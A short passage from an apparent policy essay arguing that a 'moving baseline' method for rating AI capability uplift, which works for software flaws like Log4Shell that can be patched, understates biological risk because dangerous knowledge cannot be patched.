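The moving baseline is the part least suited to biology. By the time every scanner can detect a software flaw, defenders can usually find and repair it too, so a falling capability gain often comes with better protection. Dangerous biological knowledge has no equivalent of a software update. If several models begin to give the same harmful answer, more people can get that answer and the danger grows. A rating that followed the Log4Shell example would still fall, because the capability gain from each model would approach zero.
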